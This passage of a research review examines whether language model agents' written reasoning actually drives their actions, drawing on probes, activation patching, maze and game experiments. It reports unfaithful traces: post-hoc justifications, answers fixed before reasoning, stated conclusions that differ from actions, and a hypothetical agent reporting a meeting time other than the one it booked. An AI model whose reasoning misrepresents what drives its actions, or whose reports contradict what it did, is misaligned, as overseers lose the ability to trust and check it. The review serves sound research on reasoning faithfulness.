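# Evidence that language model agents' reasoning links problem analysis to generated responses

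## What it would mean for reasoning to link a problem to a response

A language model agent is a system in which a language model reads a situation, often writes out some reasoning, and then takes an action, such as running a command or changing a database entry. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into the model and a "harness", the code that builds the model's input, runs the tools it calls and feeds the results back. The harness, fixed role instructions and format templates together make up the agent's scaffold.

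A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. It reads like an account of how the agent got from the problem to its response, and many people use it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and had a language model sort them by the claims they made. About 22% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace is a true account of the model's computation. That assumption needs checking, because an agent can respond correctly for reasons missing from its trace, and it can write sound reasoning that has no effect on what it does.

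### From a request to a tool call

For example, a user might ask an assistant with access to a calendar to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday and start it no earlier than ten. The scaffold combines its fixed instructions, a description of the calendar tool and the user's request into one long text, then splits that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers.

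In each layer, an attention step carries information between positions in the text, so that the word "ten" can affect what the model computes at a later token. A second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Both steps add their output to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the total after layer ℓ as

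h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer and token. If the model represents the user's time limit before it has written anything, it does so in its activations.

After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this to a person who works at a whiteboard and loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word, so anything they need to remember has to go on the board. The comparison is close. Models do store activations from earlier passes to save time, but they could recompute everything in that store from the tokens.

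In the calendar example, the model writes a tool call to get Friday's free slots. The scaffold runs the call and appends the result: 9:00, 10:30 and 15:00. The model then writes a short trace noting that 9:00 is too early and that 10:30 is the earliest slot the user allows. It writes a second tool call with 10:30 as the new start time, and finally a message telling the user what it did. A longer task repeats this loop of reading, reasoning and acting many times.

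Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agents that reason, express one turn of this loop as a product of two probabilities:

π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) · π_exec(a | h, z).

Here h is the history so far, z is the reasoning and a is the action. The second factor depends on both the history and the reasoning. When the assistant writes its tool call, the user's request is still in the text, so the assistant can attend to it directly. The formula therefore doesn't specify how much of the history's influence on the action passes through the reasoning, which most experiments on the subject are designed to measure.

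### Four links and how each can break

The path from problem to response has four links: from the problem to the model's internal state, from that state to the written reasoning, from the reasoning to a stated conclusion, and from the conclusion to the action. Any of these links can fail even when the response looks right.

Suppose the ten o'clock limit is never represented in the model's activations, or is lost before the model needs it. The agent may still pick 10:30 because mid-morning is a common time for meetings in its training data. That choice would not reveal that the link from the problem to the model's internal state had failed.

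The activations may also represent the limit, and the limit may determine the choice, while the trace gives a different reason, such as that 10:30 leaves people time to travel. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues describe a related case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. An analysis of the model's internals found features that worked like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") alongside features that calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the carrying method taught in school.

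The link from reasoning to conclusion fails when the trace gives the wrong meeting length, calculates that a 10:30 start would overlap another appointment, and still ends with 10:30. The written steps support 15:00, but 10:30 is correct. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. In their example, a derivation gives the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without comment.

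Last, the trace may end on 15:00 while the tool call contains 10:30. The user sees the meeting at a permitted hour and has no reason to check further. The same break is more serious if the call contains 9:00 and the closing message reports 10:30. Some failures of action seem not to involve the written reasoning at all. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports cases in which a model's activations strongly indicated that it needed a tool, but the model did not call it.

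A single correct response is thus weak evidence about the links. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks that score only final answers. Changing the request is more informative. If the request has "eleven" instead of "ten", an agent with all four links intact moves the meeting to 15:00, while an agent that never registered the limit still chooses 10:30.

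### What counts as faithful reasoning

Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the response. Levy and colleagues contrast this with plausibility, which only requires that the trace convince a reader. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a trace to count as a faithful explanation:

- Its steps are causally relevant, so that replacing a step with its negation would change the answer.
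- The conclusion causally depends on the reasoning.
- The trace is complete, in that it discloses every factor that was critical to the result. It need not list every internal computation.
- The steps are sound by the standards of the task, such as logic or law.

The fourth condition, soundness, is odd because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say soundness is not a strict requirement, but they then count it among the conditions that are jointly necessary.

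A more mathematical definition comes from Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and ask whether information travels from P to A through C or takes a shortcut around it. A trace is sufficient if the answer is nearly certain once one has read the trace, that is, if the entropy H(A | C) is low. It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once one has the trace: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I stands for mutual information. And it is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. These properties are logically independent. A rationalisation can be sufficient, because it spells out the answer, without being necessary. Sufficiency and completeness concern what the trace contains, but necessity concerns cause and effect, and no amount of reading transcripts can establish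 it. (The part of the problem's effect on the response that passes through the trace is the quantity that statisticians call mediation.)

Most experiments measure something narrower than whether reasoning links a problem to a response. In a common design, researchers add a hint to the prompt, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning trace. This tests whether the trace is complete with respect to that one factor, so a model's "faithfulness rate" should usually be reported with the measure that produced it.

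### Rival accounts of the same behaviour

When an agent reasons and then responds correctly, there are at least three possible explanations. Another concerns cases where the reasoning and the response don't seem to match.

The first possibility is that the model uses its written reasoning to produce its response. One argument for this is theoretical. A model has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass allows only a fixed number of operations in sequence. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a single pass therefore cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem, whereas a model that writes down intermediate results can take as many steps as it needs. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) provides experimental support. In its experiments, agents that had to keep track of locked files often acted on reasoning that the experimenters had swapped in from a different version of the situation.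 However, a model can rely on written reasoning that doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes a number sequence but adds ten to every value it writes down and subtracts ten when it reads the value back. The program needs these values to compute the sequence, but someone who took them at face value would get every number wrong.

On another account, the model settles on a response first and then uses reasoning to justify it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that the model has fixed before its chain of thought begins. Barez and colleagues cite a trigonometry problem given to a model with a hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4, but analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because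 that value led to 4. A model can also settle on an answer partway through its reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open-weight models internally committed to an answer with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two times often differed, usually because the model kept reasoning after it had committed.

The response may also come from remembered facts and depend little on the details of the problem. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from memorisation, which reproduces a text seen in training, and from what they call comprehension, which relies on learned associations and still works when the problem is reworded. Both can produce right answers. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes an agent that had to accept a premise denying human-caused climate change. Its final answer was almost identical to the one it gave without the premise (similarity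 score 0.97). This is only one audit log, and the standard answer on this topic is so familiar that one would expect the agent to rely on memory.

Finally, an apparent gap between reasoning and response may come from how it is measured. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three classifiers to check whether 10,276 traces acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer. The measured faithfulness rates were 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%, and one model ranked first of twelve under one classifier and seventh under another. The results differed mostly because some classifiers counted a mention of the hint as enough, while others required the trace to treat it as a reason. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found a larger effect in agents that play poker. When a program inferred the agent's conclusion from phrases in its free text, 22% to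 26% of actions appeared to contradict that conclusion. When two of the models stated their decision in a labelled line, the figure fell to between 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often picked out an option that the agent mentioned and then rejected.

The three stories about the agent make different predictions. In the calendar example they come out roughly as follows.

| Account | Can one read "10:30" from the activations before the trace starts? | The request now has "eleven" | The request keeps "ten", but the trace comes from the "eleven" version |
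|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning does the work | No, or only weakly | Agent picks 15:00 | Agent picks 15:00 |
| The response is settled first | Yes | Agent picks 15:00 | Agent keeps 10:30 |
| The response is remembered | Yes | Agent keeps 10:30 | Agent keeps 10:30 |

Real results are rarely this clear-cut. An agent can initially lean towards one response and still change it while reasoning, and how much the reasoning affects the response probably differs between easy and hard tasks. Moving a meeting takes so few steps that the model may well be able to settle on a response in one pass through its layers.

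### Reading activations, and why decodable does not mean used

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them. To test whether the assistant represents the time limit, they would record activations from many requests, some with a limit and some without, and fit a probe ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are learned weights, and g turns the result into a prediction. They often score the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

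A high score shows that the information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can extract it. This needs checking, because a flexible probe can learn accidental patterns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. They also warn that a low score may only mean the probe was too simple.

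The bigger difficulty is that the model may never use what the probe finds. Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from some last-layer activations that no longer affected the model's prediction. Replacing middle-layer activations flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that a probe may predict a later event from current activations because the model is anticipating that event, or just because the same information is useful for the current word.

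Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the difference for one probe, which read truthfulness from the activations of an open model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, as the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They broke the activations down into thousands of simpler features, then ranked the features by how strongly the probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing features that appeared in both flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The result covers one model and a two-way choice, but it shows that an accurate probe can rely mostly on features that have little effect on the model's answer.

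### Intervening on activations and on text

Researchers test what a model uses by changing something and watching the response. Steering adds a direction v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations h during a run: h′ = h + αv. A common way to get v is to average the activations over each of two sets of prompts, such as requests with and without a time limit, and subtract one average from the other. If adding v makes the assistant avoid early slots, the direction influences its behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that steering can shift several features at once or work through routes the model does not normally use, and that a direction found in one setting may fail in another.

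Activation patching transplants activations from one run into another. One would run the assistant on the request with "eleven", record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and insert them at the same place in the run with "ten". The effect is M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is some measure of the output, such as how much more probable "10:30" is than "15:00". A large effect shows that the patched activations carry information the response depends on, and repeating the test at other layers and tokens helps locate that information.

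A null result is harder to interpret. Models often hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy changes nothing. An edit may also miss the information that the response depends on. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' actions followed pieces of reasoning transplanted from other decisions, while the activation edits the researchers tried gave only limited control over actions.

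Such transplants are interventions on text, so they need no access to the model's internals. Researchers delete steps, insert mistakes, cut the trace short or swap in another one. These tests give direct evidence about whether the response depends on the reasoning, but an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, and the scores are open to dispute. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several automatic metrics with human labels. The standard metric, based on removing steps, tended to contradict the labels. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful matched or beat every purpose-built metric, with an AUROC of 0.696, and only a language model acting as judge did better, at 0.782.

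### Mapping a trace and checking its consistency

The remaining kinds of test use what the agent writes and does. In one, researchers map the structure of the trace by splitting it into steps, labeling what each step does and drawing the dependencies between them. For the calendar assistant, a map would show whether, in its trace, the assistant mentions the limit, rules out 9:00 before it picks a slot, and considers 15:00 at all. It would not show which of these steps affected its response.

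Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how well the text of a reasoning step shows its effect on the final answer. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its trace and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. They measured each step's importance by how much that rate changed from just before the step to just after it. In one geometry problem, two steps that read almost alike both proposed looking for an error. One had no effect on the outcome, while the other raised the chance of reaching the correct final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that judged importance from the text alone did better than a simple baseline, but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

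Checks of internal consistency compare an agent's statements with each other and with its action. Wang had poker agents write down their estimated chance of winning, the odds on offer, the rule they were applying and their decision, then tested whether the decision followed from the rule and whether the action matched the decision. The method needs no answer key, so it is useful when nobody knows what the right action was, but it does need conclusions that a program can read reliably. It also cannot show that the reasoning caused the decision, because a model can make a choice first and then write a justification that passes every check.

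## How agents represent a problem internally and whether they act on it

To test whether an agent acts on what it represents, researchers need to know what it should represent. This is hard to determine for a calendar assistant but easier in a grid world, a small maze in which an agent moves one cell at a time. The experimenters know the full state of the maze and can calculate the best move from every cell. Two linked studies with several authors in common used such mazes to test OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. In the first, the researchers tried to read the maze from the model's activations. In the second, they tried to measure how well the agent's moves fit what they had read.

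### Navigating a visible maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model a text map of a maze, with one token per cell, and asked it for one move at a time. The map showed the walls, the goal and the agent's position, so the agent didn't need to explore or remember anything. When the researchers tried hiding parts of the maze, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking headed for dead ends it had already seen.

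The mazes ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and wall density ranged from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze with no circular paths). For each of 30 combinations of size and density, the researchers generated ten mazes and ran the agent ten times on each. They compared its moves with the shortest paths calculated by a search algorithm. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

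This pattern fits an agent that heads for the goal and makes more mistakes as planning gets harder. To check whether incidental features of the layout explained the pattern, the researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes affects how hard a maze is, and none made a statistically significant difference across 300 pairs of mazes. However, the test measures an overall shift in performance, so it could miss some biases. If an agent tends to move right, for example, rotating a random set of mazes makes some easier for it and others harder, so the overall result may hardly change.

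Another experiment added objects that look like goals. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

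Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained at some length how to use keys and doors.

### Reading a map from the activations

The researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model began its reasoning trace. They trained a probe that takes an activation vector and the coordinates of one cell, and predicts whether that cell holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Running the probe on every cell produces what the researchers call a cognitive map, a term from research on how rats learn mazes.

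A two-layer probe, which is a small neural network, labelled about 70% of cells correctly, with its highest accuracy, 75.7%, in 11×11 mazes. A linear probe labelled only 39.1% correctly in mazes of that size. Arghal and colleagues think this suggests that the model encodes the maze non-linearly, but the comparison may be unfair because the linear probe can only add a score for the activations to a score for the coordinates. This limits how well it can identify the one particular cell the agent is in.

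Othello-GPT, an example van Duijn and colleagues discuss, is a precedent for caution here. It is a small model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The first researchers to recover the board state from its activations used non-linear probes. Others later found that they could also use linear probes if they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

The maps from GPT-OSS-20B were blurry. The probe recognised the goal's cell in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on maze size, and the agent's cell in 72% to 100%, but it also gave neighbouring cells the same labels. The single most probable cell was, on average, less than two steps from the true position, even in 15×15 mazes. The probe identified walls poorly. Some of the blur may come from the probe's training, in which the researchers repeated examples of rare cell types until these were as frequent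 as the most common type. This tends to make a probe overuse the rare labels.

They also varied the layer and trained separate probes for each maze size. The middle layer gave the best maps. The separate probes were more accurate in small mazes and about equally accurate from 11×11 upwards. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one lucky choice of probe, but they don't measure how much of the map the probe itself computes.

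When the researchers repeated the exercise at the end of the reasoning trace, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. They interpret this as the activations shifting from describing the maze to selecting the next move. The model could still have access to the maze, because the text map is still in the prompt and the probe covers only three tokens.

### Whether the moves fit the decoded map

An agent might make a wrong move because it represents the maze wrongly, in which case the move should make sense on the agent's own map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate representation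 of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The 57.9% is hard to interpret alone, since a wrong move can match a wrong map by luck. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right in the real maze for the smallest mazes (7×7), and 61.1% for the largest (15×15). Combining these rates with the accuracies gives a rough estimate that, in the smallest mazes, about 9% of all moves were right only in the real maze and about 1% only on the decoded map. Most errors in those maps were therefore probably the probe's and not the agent's. In the largest mazes, each figure was about 13%. If the map's errors were unrelated to the agent's, the real maze should have fitted the moves better than the decoded map did. The equal figures are therefore some evidence that, in large mazes, the probe picked up mistakes the agent acted on.

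Activation patching gave a weaker result. The researchers made pairs of 7×7 mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and therefore required different moves. Patching a single layer from one run into the other never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the maze tokens. Patching every layer at once did change it, either at the maze tokens or at the token just before the answer. But replacing all the activations for the maze is close to showing the model the other maze, so the experiment leaves open whether the information that the probe reads causes the moves.

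### Decoding several moves ahead

The researchers also looked for plans by recording activations at the start of 3,000 runs and training a probe to predict the next ten moves all at once. A probe that predicted one move at a time could base later predictions on earlier ones, and might produce a sensible route that the activations didn't contain.

| First moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Guessing |
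|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

These figures come from a two-layer probe, which did best overall. It predicted the first one to four moves better from activations after reasoning than from those before, but longer sequences were easier to predict from the activations before reasoning. This fits the finding that the decoded map gets worse as the next move becomes clearer. Making the probe larger did not consistently improve the results, which suggests that the probe wasn't solving the maze on its own.

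Guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though, because routes through a maze often run straight for several cells. A probe that detected only the first direction could beat 0.1% by repeating it. The agent also got a new prompt and reasoned again before every move, so the probe was predicting what the agent went on to do. A rough map of the maze would help with that even if the model had not yet planned a route.

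### Splitting regret into two parts

Okcu and colleagues studied why an agent fails even when its activations contain the information it needs. They used one fixed 9×9 maze in which the agent must collect a key, unlock a door and reach the goal. The task state consists of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open, which gives 142 possible states. The prompt shows the current maze and whether the agent has the key, but not its earlier moves.

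They trained separate probes for position, key and door, multiplied their probabilities, and rescaled the product to sum to one over the possible states. They call this distribution, b(s), the agent's belief, but the term refers only to what the probes recover. The agent could always look up its true position in the prompt.

They also needed to know how much the agent values each state. Because they couldn't observe this directly, they inferred it from the agent's choices, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. Each state s has a vector φ(s), the average of the model's activations in that state, and its value is a weighted sum, g(s) = θ·φ(s). If v(s, a) is the value of the state that action a leads to from s, the method assumes that the agent chooses actions with probability

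p(a | s) ∝ exp(β v(s, a)).

The researchers set β to 1 and looked for the weights θ that made the agent's actual choices as probable as possible.

With beliefs and values in hand, they calculated the expected regret Δ of a chosen action a. This is how much value the agent loses, on average, compared with an agent that always knows the true state:

Δ = E_b[max_a′ v(s, a′)] − E_b[v(s, a)].

Here E_b is the average over states, weighted by the belief, and a′ runs over all available actions. The regret splits into two parts, Δ = R + I:

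R = max_a′ E_b[v(s, a′)] − E_b[v(s, a)]

I = E_b[max_a′ v(s, a′)] − max_a′ E_b[v(s, a′)].

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not choosing the best single action under the belief. I is the value of perfect state information, what the agent would gain by learning the true state before it acts.

For example, suppose the belief gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 and state 2 a probability of 0.4, and there are two actions.

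| | State 1 (0.6) | State 2 (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Action B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Best action in each state | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

If the agent chooses B, then R = 0.60 − 0.32 = 0.28, I = 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32, and the total regret is 0.60. If it chooses A, R is zero and I is still 0.32. R for choosing B stays at 0.28 even if the agent is actually in state 2, where B is the better action, because R measures only whether the action fits the agent's belief.

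### What happened to the gap after reasoning

For the comparison, the researchers forced the model to choose a move straight after the prompt, and separately let it reason first, for 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. The held-out decisions in the table are 762 cases in states that were not in the probes' training data.

| | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | Held-out, before | Held-out, after |
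|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

The belief-action gap fell sharply while the probes became less accurate. In the held-out states, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after (chance is about 2.6%). The share of guesses within one step of the right cell fell from 95.5% to 60.8%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

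However, a less precise probe can produce much of this pattern without any change in the agent. Suppose the agent in the two-action example always chooses B and is in state 1 in 60% of decisions and state 2 in the other 40%. A perfect probe would report the right state each time. R would be 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, for an average of 0.60, and I would always be 0. A less precise probe that reported 0.6 and 0.4 every time would give R = 0.28 and I = 0.32. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but the less precise probe moves part of its regret from R to I.

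If the probes' estimates are right on average, blurring moves regret between the two parts without changing the total. In the held-out states, R fell by 0.117 and I rose by 0.088, so blurring could account for about three quarters of the fall in R. Over all decisions, it could account for half. When the researchers looked only at the 2,465 decisions where every probe's top answer was correct, the gap still fell. But the belief became more spread out in those cases too, so this check doesn't rule out blurring as an explanation.

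### What inferred values can establish

The inferred values may also be inaccurate. On held-out states, the value model predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, with four moves to choose from. R tends to rise when the agent chooses a move that the value model ranks below another, but this could happen because the agent acted against its own preferences or because the value model got them wrong. The researchers also fitted separate value models before and after reasoning, so some of the fall in R may be due to the second model fitting better.

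The method does rank neighbouring states in a way that partly explains the agent's choices. Okcu and colleagues describe this ranking as an inferred preference structure, not the model's true value function. They also fitted a value model to the best moves instead of the agent's own. In a separate maze with four rooms, this raised its prediction accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank the moves nearly perfectly, but the agent's actual moves follow that ranking much less closely. Some of this difference is expected, because the best moves follow a fixed rule, while the software picked the agent's moves with some randomness.

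The most direct evidence of a gap between what an agent represents and what it does comes from three decisions, and it doesn't rely on inferred values. In each, the agent walked into a wall although the model, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, and a separate question may bring out information that the model did not use when it chose its move.

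### A similar gap in games with known payoffs

The rules of a game state what each outcome is worth, so researchers don't have to infer values. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used the term "belief-action gap" some months earlier for a closely related failure. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B play repeated games in which each player chooses between two actions. The prompt listed the payoffs and all previous rounds, and the opponent chose its actions at random with fixed probabilities.

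A linear probe estimated those probabilities from the model's activations. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

This is stronger evidence that models fail to use available information, though the information need not be a hidden belief. A similar probe given the game history instead of the activations estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well, and one can approximate that strategy by counting past moves. Making the decoded belief more visible by putting it into the prompt changed the models' choices but did not consistently raise their payoffs. Some of the loss came from the models' preference for particular action letters.

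The two sets of experiments gave different results on how reliable a model's own statements are compared with probes. In the games, probes did better than the model's statements about hidden facts in four of five tests. In a small comparison in the maze, the model's statements about neighbouring walls were always right, while probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The results may differ because the model can look up a wall in the prompt but has to infer an opponent's strategy.

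### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the agent's choice changed as it reasoned. They cut each of 1,276 reasoning traces at up to 80 points, appended a fixed phrase to prompt an answer, and recorded the probability of each move. The commitment point is the earliest cut after which the most probable move no longer changes.

The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the trace. The average probability of the move that the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The agent's preferred move changed an average of six times before commitment. In the shortest quarter of traces, the median commitment point came 32% of the way through, compared with 60% in the longest quarter.

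The content of the reasoning also changed after commitment. The share of sentences that described the maze fell from 68% to 29%, and the share that worked towards a solution rose from 25% to 45%. Both changes were larger than one would expect just from being later in a trace.

In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the agent stated its final choice in the trace. The commitment point nearly always came before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. This gap does not necessarily mean the decision was hidden, because a written choice counted only if it appeared in a concluding sentence and no later sentence mentioned another move, and such a sentence will usually come late. In 63% of all decisions, the agent had already mentioned some candidate move in the trace by the commitment point.

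To test whether the agent changes its preferred move when it corrects a mistake, the researchers asked the model at successive points in its reasoning whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Only 14 of the 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with a change in the correctness of any answer. In 66 of the 161 cases where the preference went from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. But the questions cover only the agent's immediate surroundings, and a mistake about a distant corridor could change its route without affecting any of the answers.

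A forced answer shows what the model would choose if stopped at that point. At the last cut, forced answers matched the agent's actual move in every decision, which supports the method. But a forced answer doesn't show that the model has finished deciding. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance of at least one later change. Every trace has a commitment point by definition, because its last stretch always has a stable favourite, and that point can only be found by looking back from the end.

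### Changing the text and changing the activations

The researchers also used the forced-answer method to test what the choice depends on. They combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of a reasoning trace from another, where the agent had made a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model assigned the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the trace they used. It assigned 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that belonged to the prompt. The prompt still had some influence, since the top choice followed the trace in only 68.9% of cases when they transplanted 90% of it, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and the trace matched.

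The result for the earliest cut is surprisingly strong. With only a tenth of the trace in place, the transplanted move had a probability of around 0.6 or more, compared with an average of 0.35 for the eventual move over the same stretch of ordinary runs. This may be because the pairs included unusually clear decisions.

The researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct. This always changed the forced answer when the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and changed it in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the answer in 9.6% of cases. So even a settled choice can be quite easy to overturn. But the model had to answer immediately after reading the claim, and with more room to reason it might have checked the maze and rejected the claim.

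Edits to the activations had much less effect. The researchers worked with the last 12 tokens of reasoning before the forced answer:

- Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction of equal size.
- Replacing a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended move.
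- Replacing all the activations for the 12 tokens at one layer produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases, at the best layer they tried.

Okcu and colleagues contrast these results with a successful probe, which used activations from the same tokens to predict how settled the model's choice was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The contrast is less striking because the edits tried to change a different property, which move the model chose. The edits also left the earlier tokens unchanged, and later layers could still use them.

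Steering has worked somewhat better in other experiments. Sobotka and colleagues used the directions from their probes to steer models towards a different belief about the opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices closer to the target in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying the belief a model had not chosen shifted its decision in the intended direction well above chance, while adding noise had no similar effect. In both experiments, a shift in the right direction counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than making an agent choose one specific move out of four.

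### Whether the evidence concerns only bare models

van Duijn and colleagues distinguish behavioural evidence, which comes from what a model does, from representational evidence about what its activations encode and mechanistic evidence about whether it uses that information. Their textbook has a table of the research on each level. For agents studied in interaction, it leaves the representational and mechanistic entries on world models blank, and the text describes such evidence on agents as "mostly absent". Most of what is known would then concern bare models, which answer a prompt without acting on anything.

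Some evidence about internal representations comes from models that act over multiple steps. Arghal and colleagues decoded maps from an agent that acts in a maze and sees the result, and Sobotka and colleagues probed models in repeated games. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes probes on Llama-2-7B agents at successive steps of tasks in two simulated environments, ScienceWorld and the household world ALFWorld.

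These mazes require little of an agent, which could justify the blank entries. Each prompt contains the whole current state and no history, so each move resembles a separate question to a bare model. High accuracy on these mazes doesn't show whether the decoded state stays up to date over a long task.

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a web agent on live websites, with a list of the available actions at each step. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the agent tried something not on the list, such as typing into a search box that the page did not have. A linear probe predicted these errors before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80.

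Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. The 85% is far better than the 3.6% in the maze, but this task is easier in one respect, because the edit only has to move the agent away from unavailable actions, whereas in the maze it had to produce one particular move. The direction also lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, so it may be tied more to the format than to any general representation of which actions are available on the page.

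The researchers had less success finding the responsible parts of the model. Their best combination of attention and MLP adjustments corrected 8.9% of the errors. Patching showed that the list of actions mattered, but not which of its properties caused the errors. The source of the information also varied between steps, so a circuit that explains one step may not explain the next. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its own action history when the researchers corrupted the list.

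The mechanistic evidence better supports the view of van Duijn and colleagues. Researchers have changed agents' actions by editing activations, but they did not trace in any of these experiments how a decoded map or belief leads to a particular action.

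## Decisions that can be read from a model before it writes its reasoning

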